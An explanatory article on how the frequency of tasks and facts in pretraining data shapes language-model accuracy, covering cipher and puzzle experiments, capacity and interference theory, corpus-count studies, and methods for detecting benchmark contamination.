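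The difficulty of the task can't easily explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4 had presumably met many shift ciphers and general explanations of how they work, yet without writing out its steps it could decode only the usual shifts. This suggests that examples of some problems of a type don't necessarily help with the rest. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, a public collection of web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different balance of forum posts and explanatory articles, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

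Other tasks gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of right answers from GPT-4.

| Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 13 | 51 | Undo a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
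| Put a sentence into Pig Latin, with *-ay* endings | 39 | Do the same with *-uv* endings | 13 |

The common calculation in the fourth row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Some of the rare versions might be harder in themselves, which we can check using sorting. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order doesn't seem to be hard in general.

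In tests that kept the task the same but changed the sentence, GPT-4 did better when the correct answer was a more probable sequence of words. When it had to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was a jumble of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumble.

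Input probability had a weaker and less regular effect, as predicted. When shifting each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of jumbled ones. On three other tasks, the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was much larger for birthdays, where GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. A date of birth can't be worked out from a name, so a model without a search engine has to learn it in training.

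Encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 return every letter of a 26-letter alphabet to itself. But GPT-4 scored 51% when the output was English and 21% when the output was cipher text. This is good evidence that the probability of the text a model has to write affects its accuracy more than the probability of the text it has to read.

### One changed word against a strong prior

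Another experiment by McCoy and colleagues more closely resembles the changed puzzles. They replaced one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences with a similar-looking word that made little sense there. For example, "of their own" became "of their owl" in a question about people building a bridge. They encoded the new sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, then asked the models to decode them. Both models wrote the familiar original word more often than the correct replacement.

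Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of a candidate answer, given the question, is proportional to the product of two things:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate accounts for the input text. The second, the prior, is how probable the candidate was before the input was seen. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Given "bjy", a program that applied the cipher perfectly would assign "own" a likelihood of zero, so the prior would make no difference. Neural networks, however, rarely assign anything a probability of exactly zero.

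Suppose that "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of this sentence. Suppose also that the model's imperfect grasp of the cipher gives "bjy" a probability of 0.99 if the word is "owl" and 0.001 if it is "own". (These numbers are invented.) The odds in favour of "own" are then

10,000 × 0.001 / 0.99 ≈ 10 to 1,

or a probability of about 91%. The letters favour the right answer by almost a thousand to one, and the familiar answer still wins. If the model knew the cipher well enough to lower 0.001 to 0.00001, the odds would turn round and "owl" would have the 91%.

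The better a model has learned a task, then, the less the prior matters. The prior should matter a great deal on rare tasks, and GPT-4's wrong answers on those tasks were often famous sentences. In one case, GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 10 places in the alphabet, and it gave the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy instead of the correct sentence about a university professor.

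The same arithmetic applies to a puzzle with one changed word. In a RoR-Bench problem about two cars, a single Chinese character decides whether they drive toward each other or apart. Suppose the cars meet in 999 of every 1,000 texts with nearly this wording, and the changed character is 50 times as likely to appear in a text where they drive apart as it is to appear by misprint in one where they meet. The odds still favour the familiar answer by 999 to 50, or about 20 to 1. A model could therefore take account of the changed character and still give the familiar answer.

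This suggests that we can help a model with a variant by strengthening the evidence that something has changed or by weakening the prior. Adding a sentence that guarantees the problem contains no mistake strengthens the evidence, and it helped some models on RoR-Bench. Moving the puzzle to a new setting weakens the prior, and it helped all nine models that Malek and colleagues tested in this way. The Bayesian account predicts that a new setting would help, but so would many other accounts in which familiar wording prompts a familiar answer.

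McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a next-word predictor has to solve. They expect the model's behaviour to look roughly like a solution, but they don't claim that it computes a prior and a likelihood. They also expect that people would often read "owl" as "own" in the same sentences.

A more serious limit is that "Embers of Autoregression" leaves post-training out of its analysis. McCoy et al. guessed that next-word prediction would matter more because it takes up much more of the training. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less safe for reasoning models, which developers reward for correct answers. Even GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much more accurately when asked to work step by step, although common shifts stayed easier than rare ones. Later tests on o1 addressed whether much longer working removes the difference.

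### A puzzle whose rare cases are the easy ones

Rare problems are often harder than common ones, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) found a case where the rare problems are less difficult than the common ones. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small model, with the same general design as the one behind ChatGPT, only on solutions to this puzzle. Each solution listed the starting board, then the moves, then a token to mark the end. A conventional algorithm generated a million solutions from random starting boards.

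The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards. It can't have done so by remembering the boards, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the test boards were new. But it failed on a board one move from being solved, and on an already solved board, where it only had to produce the end token. In both cases it played a few moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

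Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would contain about 0.3 such boards on average. Yet the model had seen the puzzle's last move a million times, because every solution ends with it. That move had come after a long run of other moves, and almost certainly never straight after the starting board. Seeing the right move in training was not enough when it always came at a different point in the solution.

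This result clearly shows that rarity can cause failure even when a problem is easy. It doesn't show how often that happens in large language models, whose training data contains many easy problems along with much else. The easy boards were also absent, or nearly absent, from Bhatia's data. But in trillions of tokens of web text, a task that makes up only a millionth of the data still appears many times, and one might expect a model to learn it eventually.

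### Common tasks take up the room first

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts with a very simple network that has to learn up to 32 tasks at once. For each task, the network must compute outputs from a list of numbers. These outputs depend on several features, which are particular combinations of those numbers. The network has room for only N features, where N is the width of a layer that all the tasks share, so it may learn some features and not others.

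Write π for the frequency of a task, as a share of the training examples, and λ for the importance of one of its features, which is how much error on that task the feature removes. The utility of the feature is then

u = π × λ

In this set-up, the features of different tasks don't overlap, so leaving out a feature adds exactly its utility to the network's average error. The network therefore has the lowest possible error when it keeps the N features with the largest utilities. Huang and colleagues prove this, and the trained networks in their simulations closely matched this result.

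Take two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. Let the importance of each task's features fall as 1/j², so that the first has importance 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The utilities then rank like this:

| Place | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.24 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.11 |
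| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. Its fourth feature slightly improves performance on the common task, although learning the rare task's first feature instead would have removed more than half of the error on the rare task. A network with room for five features learns that first feature, but it needs room for ten to learn the rare task's second (0.0125).

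More data of the same kind doesn't change the ranking, because the proportions stay the same. When Huang and colleagues trained some of their networks for a million steps instead of 100,000, those networks still made no progress on the tasks they had failed to fit. Raising the rare task's share of the examples would change the ranking. At 12%, its first feature would move up to third, behind features with utilities of 0.88 and 0.22.

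Frequency is only one of the two factors in the formula. In simulations where some tasks needed more features than others, utility still predicted the order in which tasks were learned, but frequency alone did not. The other factor is very hard to measure for natural tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not try to vary it in their experiments with language models.

### How a small network forgets

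The ranking describes the result of training. Each example of the rare task changes the network a little along the way, and the ranking doesn't explain what happens to those changes.

Training goes through the data in batches. For each batch, the algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. If a common task and a rare task depend on the same parameters, the adjustments for one can undo those for the other, an effect called gradient interference. This affects the rare task more because many common batches come between one rare batch and the next.

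The smallest example has one neuron and two tasks. One can picture the neuron as a pointer that can turn between two directions at right angles, one useful for the common task and the other for the rare one. A rare batch turns it slightly away from the common direction. Each common batch then shrinks that angle by a factor of about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. After G common batches, the fraction of the angle that remains is roughly

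e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01 and 100 common batches between rare ones, that is e⁻², or about 14%. The network makes a little progress on the rare task, then loses most of it before the next rare batch. With two neurons, each can settle on a different task.

Extra width also helps indirectly, by reducing the gradient from the common tasks. Huang and colleagues show that the size of this gradient is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where δ is the remaining error on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and λ₁ is the largest utility among those tasks' features. A wide network can bring δ close to zero. Common batches then hardly move the parameters, so whatever the network has learned about the rare task survives until the next rare example.

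To check this, the researchers withheld examples of the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied them all in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks forgot what they had learned from each batch before the next one arrived, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

### New tasks in the pretraining of a language model

These networks are very different from language models, so Huang and colleagues also pretrained OLMo models in five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models are from an earlier generation of the family that includes Olmo 3. The researchers trained them on ordinary text from Dolma, a public corpus, and added two invented tasks at controlled frequencies.

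For both tasks, the researchers picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task has two of these tokens and a third that marks whether the first has the smaller value. In "resort zebrafish pony", "pony" means that "resort" has the smaller value. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the last two digits of the sum of the first two values. Nothing in normal text could help a model with either task, so the researchers controlled the coverage exactly. They trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and kept the other half for testing.

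The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of 50,000 batches and 210 billion tokens would include only about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did well on pairs they had not trained on, which a model can only do if it has learned something about the hidden values. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the internal activations that seemed to encode the order of the 100 tokens. When they swapped values along this direction, the model's answer changed as expected from that order 96% of the time. The addition task was harder, and only larger models trained on it at higher frequencies generalised to new pairs.

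Model size mattered more when the comparison task was rare in training, which a general advantage of larger models would not explain. The researchers compared models at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes then did about equally well on the comparison task. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on it, each at a different level, while the larger ones kept improving.

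There is less evidence that interference is the cause, but it supports the same conclusion. Models learned the task less well when the same total number of examples came in bursts of 100 every 100 batches instead of one per batch. The researchers also measured, for selected neurons in the first layer, how far the gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and varied widely from batch to batch. In the billion-parameter model, it averaged practically zero.

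The researchers set the frequencies themselves and kept the task fixed, so this experiment supports a causal claim that counts in natural text can't support alone. In ordinary text, a common problem may also be simple or well explained. Here, changing only the task's frequency or the model's size changed whether the model learned the task.

It is less certain how far the result applies to current models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test larger models, very long training or more extreme frequencies. They also present their account as part of the explanation, alongside limits on what a small network can represent and how efficiently it learns from each example.

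The invented tasks also had nothing in common with the rest of the data, whereas the jug puzzle shares its arithmetic with millions of other pages. A rare problem made of common parts may need little extra capacity in the model. The theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the features of different tasks never overlap. Ruis and colleagues' finding that the same documents helped with many different calculations suggests that real tasks overlap considerably. The invented tasks are therefore probably close to a worst case, and rare problems that reuse familiar methods should be easier to learn than the experiment implies.

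If the account is right, the number of examples a model needs to learn a task depends on the model's size. A puzzle type that appears once per batch might be too hard for a small model but easy for a large one trained on the same data. Developers can also change the training mixture, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model. A task that is rare on the web may be common in post-training, so predictions based on web text alone will sometimes include failures that don't happen.

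## Does accuracy follow frequency in the training data?

Huang and colleagues could choose how often their invented tasks appeared in training. Researchers don't control how often multiplication or poets' birthplaces appear on the web, so to study real problems they usually count what a corpus already contains and compare the counts with a model's accuracy. This requires public training data, so much of the work uses GPT-J, Pythia and other models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of mostly English text.

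Accuracy often does follow the counts, but common material also tends to be easier or more famous.

### Counting numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked whether models are better at arithmetic with common numbers. They counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, and also how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other. They then gave GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 5,000 multiplication questions such as "What is 23 times 18?". The first number was always below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. To summarise the results, they sorted the first numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

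Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between questions with common numbers and those with rare ones was 78 points. The gap was 90 points when the researchers sorted the questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. For addition, accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so a lack of exposure to the numbers themselves is probably not the problem.

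Number size could explain much of this, because small numbers are both more common in ordinary text and easier to multiply than large ones. The most frequent 10% here is only about ten numbers, presumably including 1, 2 and 10, and a person would also multiply by those more reliably than by 87. Counting how often a number appears near the answer doesn't separate frequency from size, because small products are also common and easy. The gap of 78 points therefore probably overstates the effect of frequency, perhaps by a lot.

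Comparing numbers of similar size is fairer. GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, although 24 is slightly larger. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

They also tested conversions between units of time. Given eight solved examples, GPT-J converted years to months correctly 45% of the time, with a 55-point gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. It converted decades to years correctly 99.6% of the time, with no gap. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, so a model can handle rare numbers as well as common ones if the rule is simple enough for it to learn.

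### Counting facts

A model has to learn facts such as birthdays, poets' birthplaces and the details of scholarly references from text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents from which a model could have learned each fact. They used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each to a database entry, so that different names for the same thing count together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

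A document can mention Dante and his birthplace without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Counting documents that lack the answer would normally weaken a real relationship between document count and accuracy rather than create a false one, and the relationship was still strong. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about ten thousand.

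Fame could confound this relationship, because famous people appear in more documents of every kind and questions about them may be easier for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the number of documents mentioning only the question's entity, or only the answer's. But neither count predicted accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Evidently, a famous name doesn't help much if the training text rarely connects it with the answer.

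Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found something similar in a more controlled setting. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, after marking the mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". Accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed either entity's page views or how often that entity appeared overall. Still, such controls can't fully separate fame from exposure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 2,000 people, places and other entities, exposure in pretraining data correlates strongly with Wikipedia page views.

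Language models did worse on questions about rare facts because they lacked the facts, not because the questions were harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by giving people the relevant Wikipedia text, and these people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Language models showed the same trend when the researchers gave them the right paragraph.

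Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing all documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the test is imprecise. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and removing every document that connects Dante with Florence also removes much of what the corpus contains about Dante.

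How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully determine whether a model will know it. Over successive stretches of training, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model learned some facts that had appeared between one and ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. For common facts, it also did somewhat better when the text named both entities instead of calling one of them "he" or "the team".

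### Do a model's probabilities follow the corpus?

A model could answer correctly by copying a common association or by using a skill. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these apart by comparing the probabilities a model gives to phrases with how often those phrases occur together in its training data.

They started by pairing short phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer, using a program that rates similarity of meaning. For the Dante question, one pair might be "poet Dante" and "Florence". They then searched the Pile for both phrases and estimated the probability of the answer phrase y given the question phrase x:

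P(y | x) = (documents containing both x and y) / (occurrences of x)

In an invented example where "poet Dante" occurred 1,000 times and 400 documents contained both phrases, this ratio would be 0.4. The researchers compared it with the probability that a Pythia model gave to "Florence" when given the question. They repeated this for every pair in a benchmark and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They call this correlation distributional memorisation.

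The correlation was above 0.35 on trivia questions and rose with model size, but on MMLU it was weaker and fell with model size. It was not significant for translation between European languages or for the word problems in GSM8K. Larger models' translations also contained more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models answer factual questions largely by memorisation and rely more on generalisation for translation and reasoning. But they define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a poor choice of phrases would look the same as good generalisation. The result for reasoning is especially weak because the Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems, so we can learn little from them about how a capable model reasons.

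The contrast between trivia and translation is more convincing. Translation quality rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile, which has few for Hungarian and many for French, but the models' probabilities didn't follow the frequencies of particular pairs. More text in a language apparently improved a general skill, much as documents showing a method helped models with arithmetic in Ruis and colleagues' study.

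### Changing the corpus

In all these counts, some other property, such as using small numbers, might make a problem both common and easy. Researchers can rule this out by training two models that differ only in their data and testing them on the same questions, so that question difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public web corpora, using the same method each time. They then compared the models on ten benchmarks. Their measure of how well a corpus matches a benchmark ignores word order and meaning and uses only word frequencies. Let Q(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) the share of the corpus's words that are w. The unigram cross-entropy is

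UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

where the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. H(Q), the entropy, depends only on the benchmark. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a benchmark consisted of just "pour" and "jug", equally often. If each made up one word in 1,024 of a corpus, the cross-entropy would be 10 bits. If "jug" made up only one word in 4,096, it would be 11 bits, a worse match.

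On every benchmark, models did better if their training corpus had a lower cross-entropy. The best corpus varied by benchmark, so this was not just because one corpus was better than the others. Among the largest models, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did best on school science questions, while the one trained on C4, an older and less selective collection, did best on two benchmarks of everyday common sense. Word frequencies predicted both results.

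The corpora also differ in other ways, such as style and quality, so Kim and colleagues varied how closely the training text matched the benchmarks within a single corpus. They kept the 20% of documents whose words best matched those of seven benchmarks and trained new models on them. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected FineWeb-Edu documents averaged 61.9% accuracy on those benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. On four other benchmarks, the difference was 0.8 points, which is within the variation between training runs. With another corpus, DCLM, the gain on the seven benchmarks was about 4 points, most of which remained after the researchers removed documents that shared long runs of words with the benchmarks.

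This shows that the choice of documents changed the scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of word frequencies, because documents that use a benchmark's vocabulary probably also cover its subjects and resemble it in style. Kim and colleagues also chose the documents with the tests in mind, so they treat the gains as an upper limit. The measure failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

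### Adding missing grammar

Researchers can run a more precise experiment with grammar, because they can add examples of a single construction to the training data. The BLiMP benchmark has 67 kinds of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small model (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine constructions on which it did worst. For each construction, they replaced 1% of the text with documents that another language model had written to include it, then trained a new model. This added only about 3,000 relevant sentences. As a control, they trained a model on text that included 1% synthetic documents targeting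 no particular construction. The table shows four of the nine constructions, with invented example sentences and the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | With untargeted text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the boys Ann likes ever sing. | The boys only Ann likes ever sing. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| It's himself that Tom blamed. | It's himself that blamed Tom. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
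| Should Tom ever leave? | Tom should ever leave. | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| The girls who met Tom blamed themselves. | The girls who met Tom blamed himself. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine constructions improved, by between 12 and 48.5 points, but two of these were still below 50% and another two were only just above it. The construction in the last row didn't improve. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the nearby noun "Tom" distracts the model from "the girls", and that the model may need many more examples.

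Adding more ordinary text helped much less than adding relevant sentences. For the construction in the second row, adding about 30 relevant sentences to the small model's training data raised its score from 37% to 72%. A model of the same size trained on 100 times as much web text scored 36%, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 50%. This fits the argument that accuracy depends on a task's share of the training data, which more text from the same sources doesn't change.

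The experiment shows that adding examples can fix a failure, so a lack of examples probably caused it. The cause isn't proven, though, because Renduchintala and Bhatia did not measure how rare the constructions were in the original training text. The added sentences also followed the benchmark's sentence patterns, so some of the gain may be shallow generalisation.

Word frequencies would miss this kind of coverage, as the words in these sentences are all common. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested the reverse case by rebuilding all 67 constructions with common or very rare words. Average accuracy for seven models was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rare words. The drop was much larger when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. For example, choosing between "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that "flounce" doesn't normally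 take an object, and accuracy on this type of pair fell by about 14 points. People who judged a sample of the sentences also made more mistakes with rare words on the constructions where the models declined, so some of the drop is due to the sentences being harder or less clear. But a model can evidently learn a construction well enough to apply it to words that were rare in its training data.

### When the common answer is wrong

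Frequency doesn't always help. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, but Brazil is much larger. Early in training, models mostly picked whichever country they had seen more often. This is a reasonable guess, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Many models then favoured the country in a particular position in the question, before they learned to compare the areas.

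To test whether the frequencies caused the early preference, the researchers trained small models on text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The preference became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Models learned to compare areas when examples of the task made up 0.1% of their training text, but not when they made up only 0.01%. The phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every model went through all of them on every task.

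Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. The fact that one part of a problem appears often in the training data can therefore predict failure as well as success. Similarly, a model can fail a changed version of a riddle because it gives the familiar answer.

### Evidence against the similarity hypothesis

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) mostly found no relationship between how closely a test resembles a model's training data and how well the model does on it, though one might expect a relationship if coverage matters. They measured resemblance in several ways, including the frequencies of word pairs and the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To compare embeddings, they searched all of the Pile or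 C4 for the document closest to each test item.

Across the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tests, none of 30 correlations between accuracy and resemblance to the training data was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Within each task, the items a model got right were no closer to the training data than those it got wrong. Accuracy did track resemblance when the researchers translated one task from English into other languages, which the models had seen much less often.

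One of their examples shows how a task's difficulty can hide any effect of resemblance to the training data. A model can often tell whether a post came from a bicycle forum or a computer science forum, but it can't tell whether someone wrote the post before or after noon. The two tasks use nearly the same text, so they resemble the training data equally.

Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hypothesis. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tests may all have been so similar to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter. Their similarity measures also didn't correlate significantly with one another, so it isn't clear what a single measure would capture. *LMD3* (2024) disputes their conclusion, arguing that similarity can explain a significant part of the variation in performance if measured the right way.

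Part of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring coverage on different rungs of the ladder. They also compared different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted or changed | Nearest rung | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues | Numbers in the question | Component terms | Different numbers in one task |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents with both entities | Semantic duplicates, roughly | Different facts, then two corpora |
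| Wang and colleagues | Related phrases in one document | Between semantic duplicates and component facts | Different phrase pairs in one task |
| Kim and colleagues | Word frequencies | Component terms | Different corpora on one test |
| Renduchintala and Bhatia | Sentences with one construction | Other items of the same type | Different corpora on one test |
| Yauney and colleagues | General resemblance | None in particular | Different tasks, and items within a task |

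The rungs explain why items similar to the training data were no easier. An article about chameleons resembles the chameleon puzzle but doesn't help anyone solve it. This fits Spiesberger and colleagues' result with passages that were similar but not duplicates.

But the crudeness of a measure can't fully explain whether it predicts performance. Kim and colleagues' word frequencies are as crude as any measure Yauney and colleagues tried, yet they predicted which corpus would produce the best model on ten benchmarks. The main difference is that Kim and colleagues compared corpora on the same tests, while Yauney and colleagues compared tasks of unequal difficulty.

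Yauney and colleagues suggested training models on corpora that vary in their similarity to a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did roughly this, choosing documents whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark questions, and found that models trained on them improved on the target tasks. When Kim and colleagues tried the same method, it raised scores on the chosen benchmarks but lowered them on others. A similarity measure can therefore be useful for choosing training data even if it can't predict which of two tasks a model will do worse on.

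Predicting where an existing model will fail requires comparing many problems on one model, and in that comparison general resemblance to the training data predicted almost nothing. Kandpal and colleagues succeeded with that kind of comparison by using a much more specific measure, the number of documents that connect a question with its answer, and by comparing questions of the same kind. The equivalent for a reasoning problem would be the number of documents that use the method needed to solve it. That count is much harder to obtain because such documents may share no names, numbers or distinctive words with the problem.

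## How is coverage measured when the training data is public?

No existing search engine can return every document that would help a model solve a given problem, so researchers search for text with shared wording or similar meaning. Searching for wording takes little enough computation to run over trillions of tokens, but it finds little beyond exact copies. Searching for meaning also finds more loosely related documents, but it takes far more computation, and someone still has to judge the results.

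### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To look for copies of a benchmark, a program splits each test item into all its overlapping n-grams and stores them in a lookup table. It then reads the training documents and flags any that contain a stored n-gram. If n is eight, a 50-word question has 43 n-grams, and the program flags a document that contains any one of them.

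*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search of this kind with n = 8. The developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of their datasets. They warn that the search can't find paraphrased or translated test items.

Developers don't agree on the best n. Spiesberger and colleagues list 10 for DeepSeek-R1, 13 for GPT-3 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-4's developers looked for a shared string of 50 characters. A small n flags uncontaminated text, and a large n misses copies with a few words changed.

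Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example of each error. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and their reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The rest of the problem keeps the same numbers and answer. The two versions share no run longer than four words ("muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market"), so a search for ten-word runs finds nothing. Lowering n to 4 would catch this copy, but it would also match every unrelated web page that contains "at the farmers' market".

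A ten-word search can also make the opposite error and treat different questions as copies. For example, two different group theory questions each ask whether two statements are true, and both list the options in the same order, from "True, True" to "False, True". The options alone make a run of twelve words, which is enough for the search to match the questions.

A stricter rule looks at how much of an item appears in the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, took 50-character stretches of each question, moving along one word at a time, and calculated

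η = (stretches that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all stretches)

A question counts as "dirty" if η is at least 80%. In DCLM, 28% of sampled MMLU questions were dirty, compared with 0.2% of GSM8K questions. In a web crawl from January 2025, 5.5% of GSM8K questions were dirty, as were 3 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition. A language model sorted the dirty questions by what the matching documents contained. Of the dirty questions in DCLM, 83% appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 1% were false alarms.

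Despite the 0.2% figure for GSM8K, the corpus could contain a reworded version of every GSM8K problem and thousands of other word problems of the same type, because neither would make a question count as dirty.

### Indexing a whole corpus

Reading through trillions of tokens again for every new question would be very slow. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. Take the text "fill the jug and empty the jug". A suffix is everything from some word to the end, so this text has seven suffixes, which sort alphabetically like this:

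| Place | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and empty the jug | 4 |
| 2 | empty the jug | 5 |
| 3 | fill the jug and empty the jug | 1 |
| 4 | jug | 7 |
| 5 | jug and empty the jug | 3 |
| 6 | the jug | 6 |
| 7 | the jug and empty the jug | 2 |

The suffix array is the last column. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "The jug" is in places 6 and 7, so it occurs twice, at words 6 and 2. A program finds the first and last of these places by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

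Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such indexes for several public corpora. The index uses 2 bytes to store each token and 5 bytes for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up 10 terabytes of disk, and one machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A query can also return the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of phrases.

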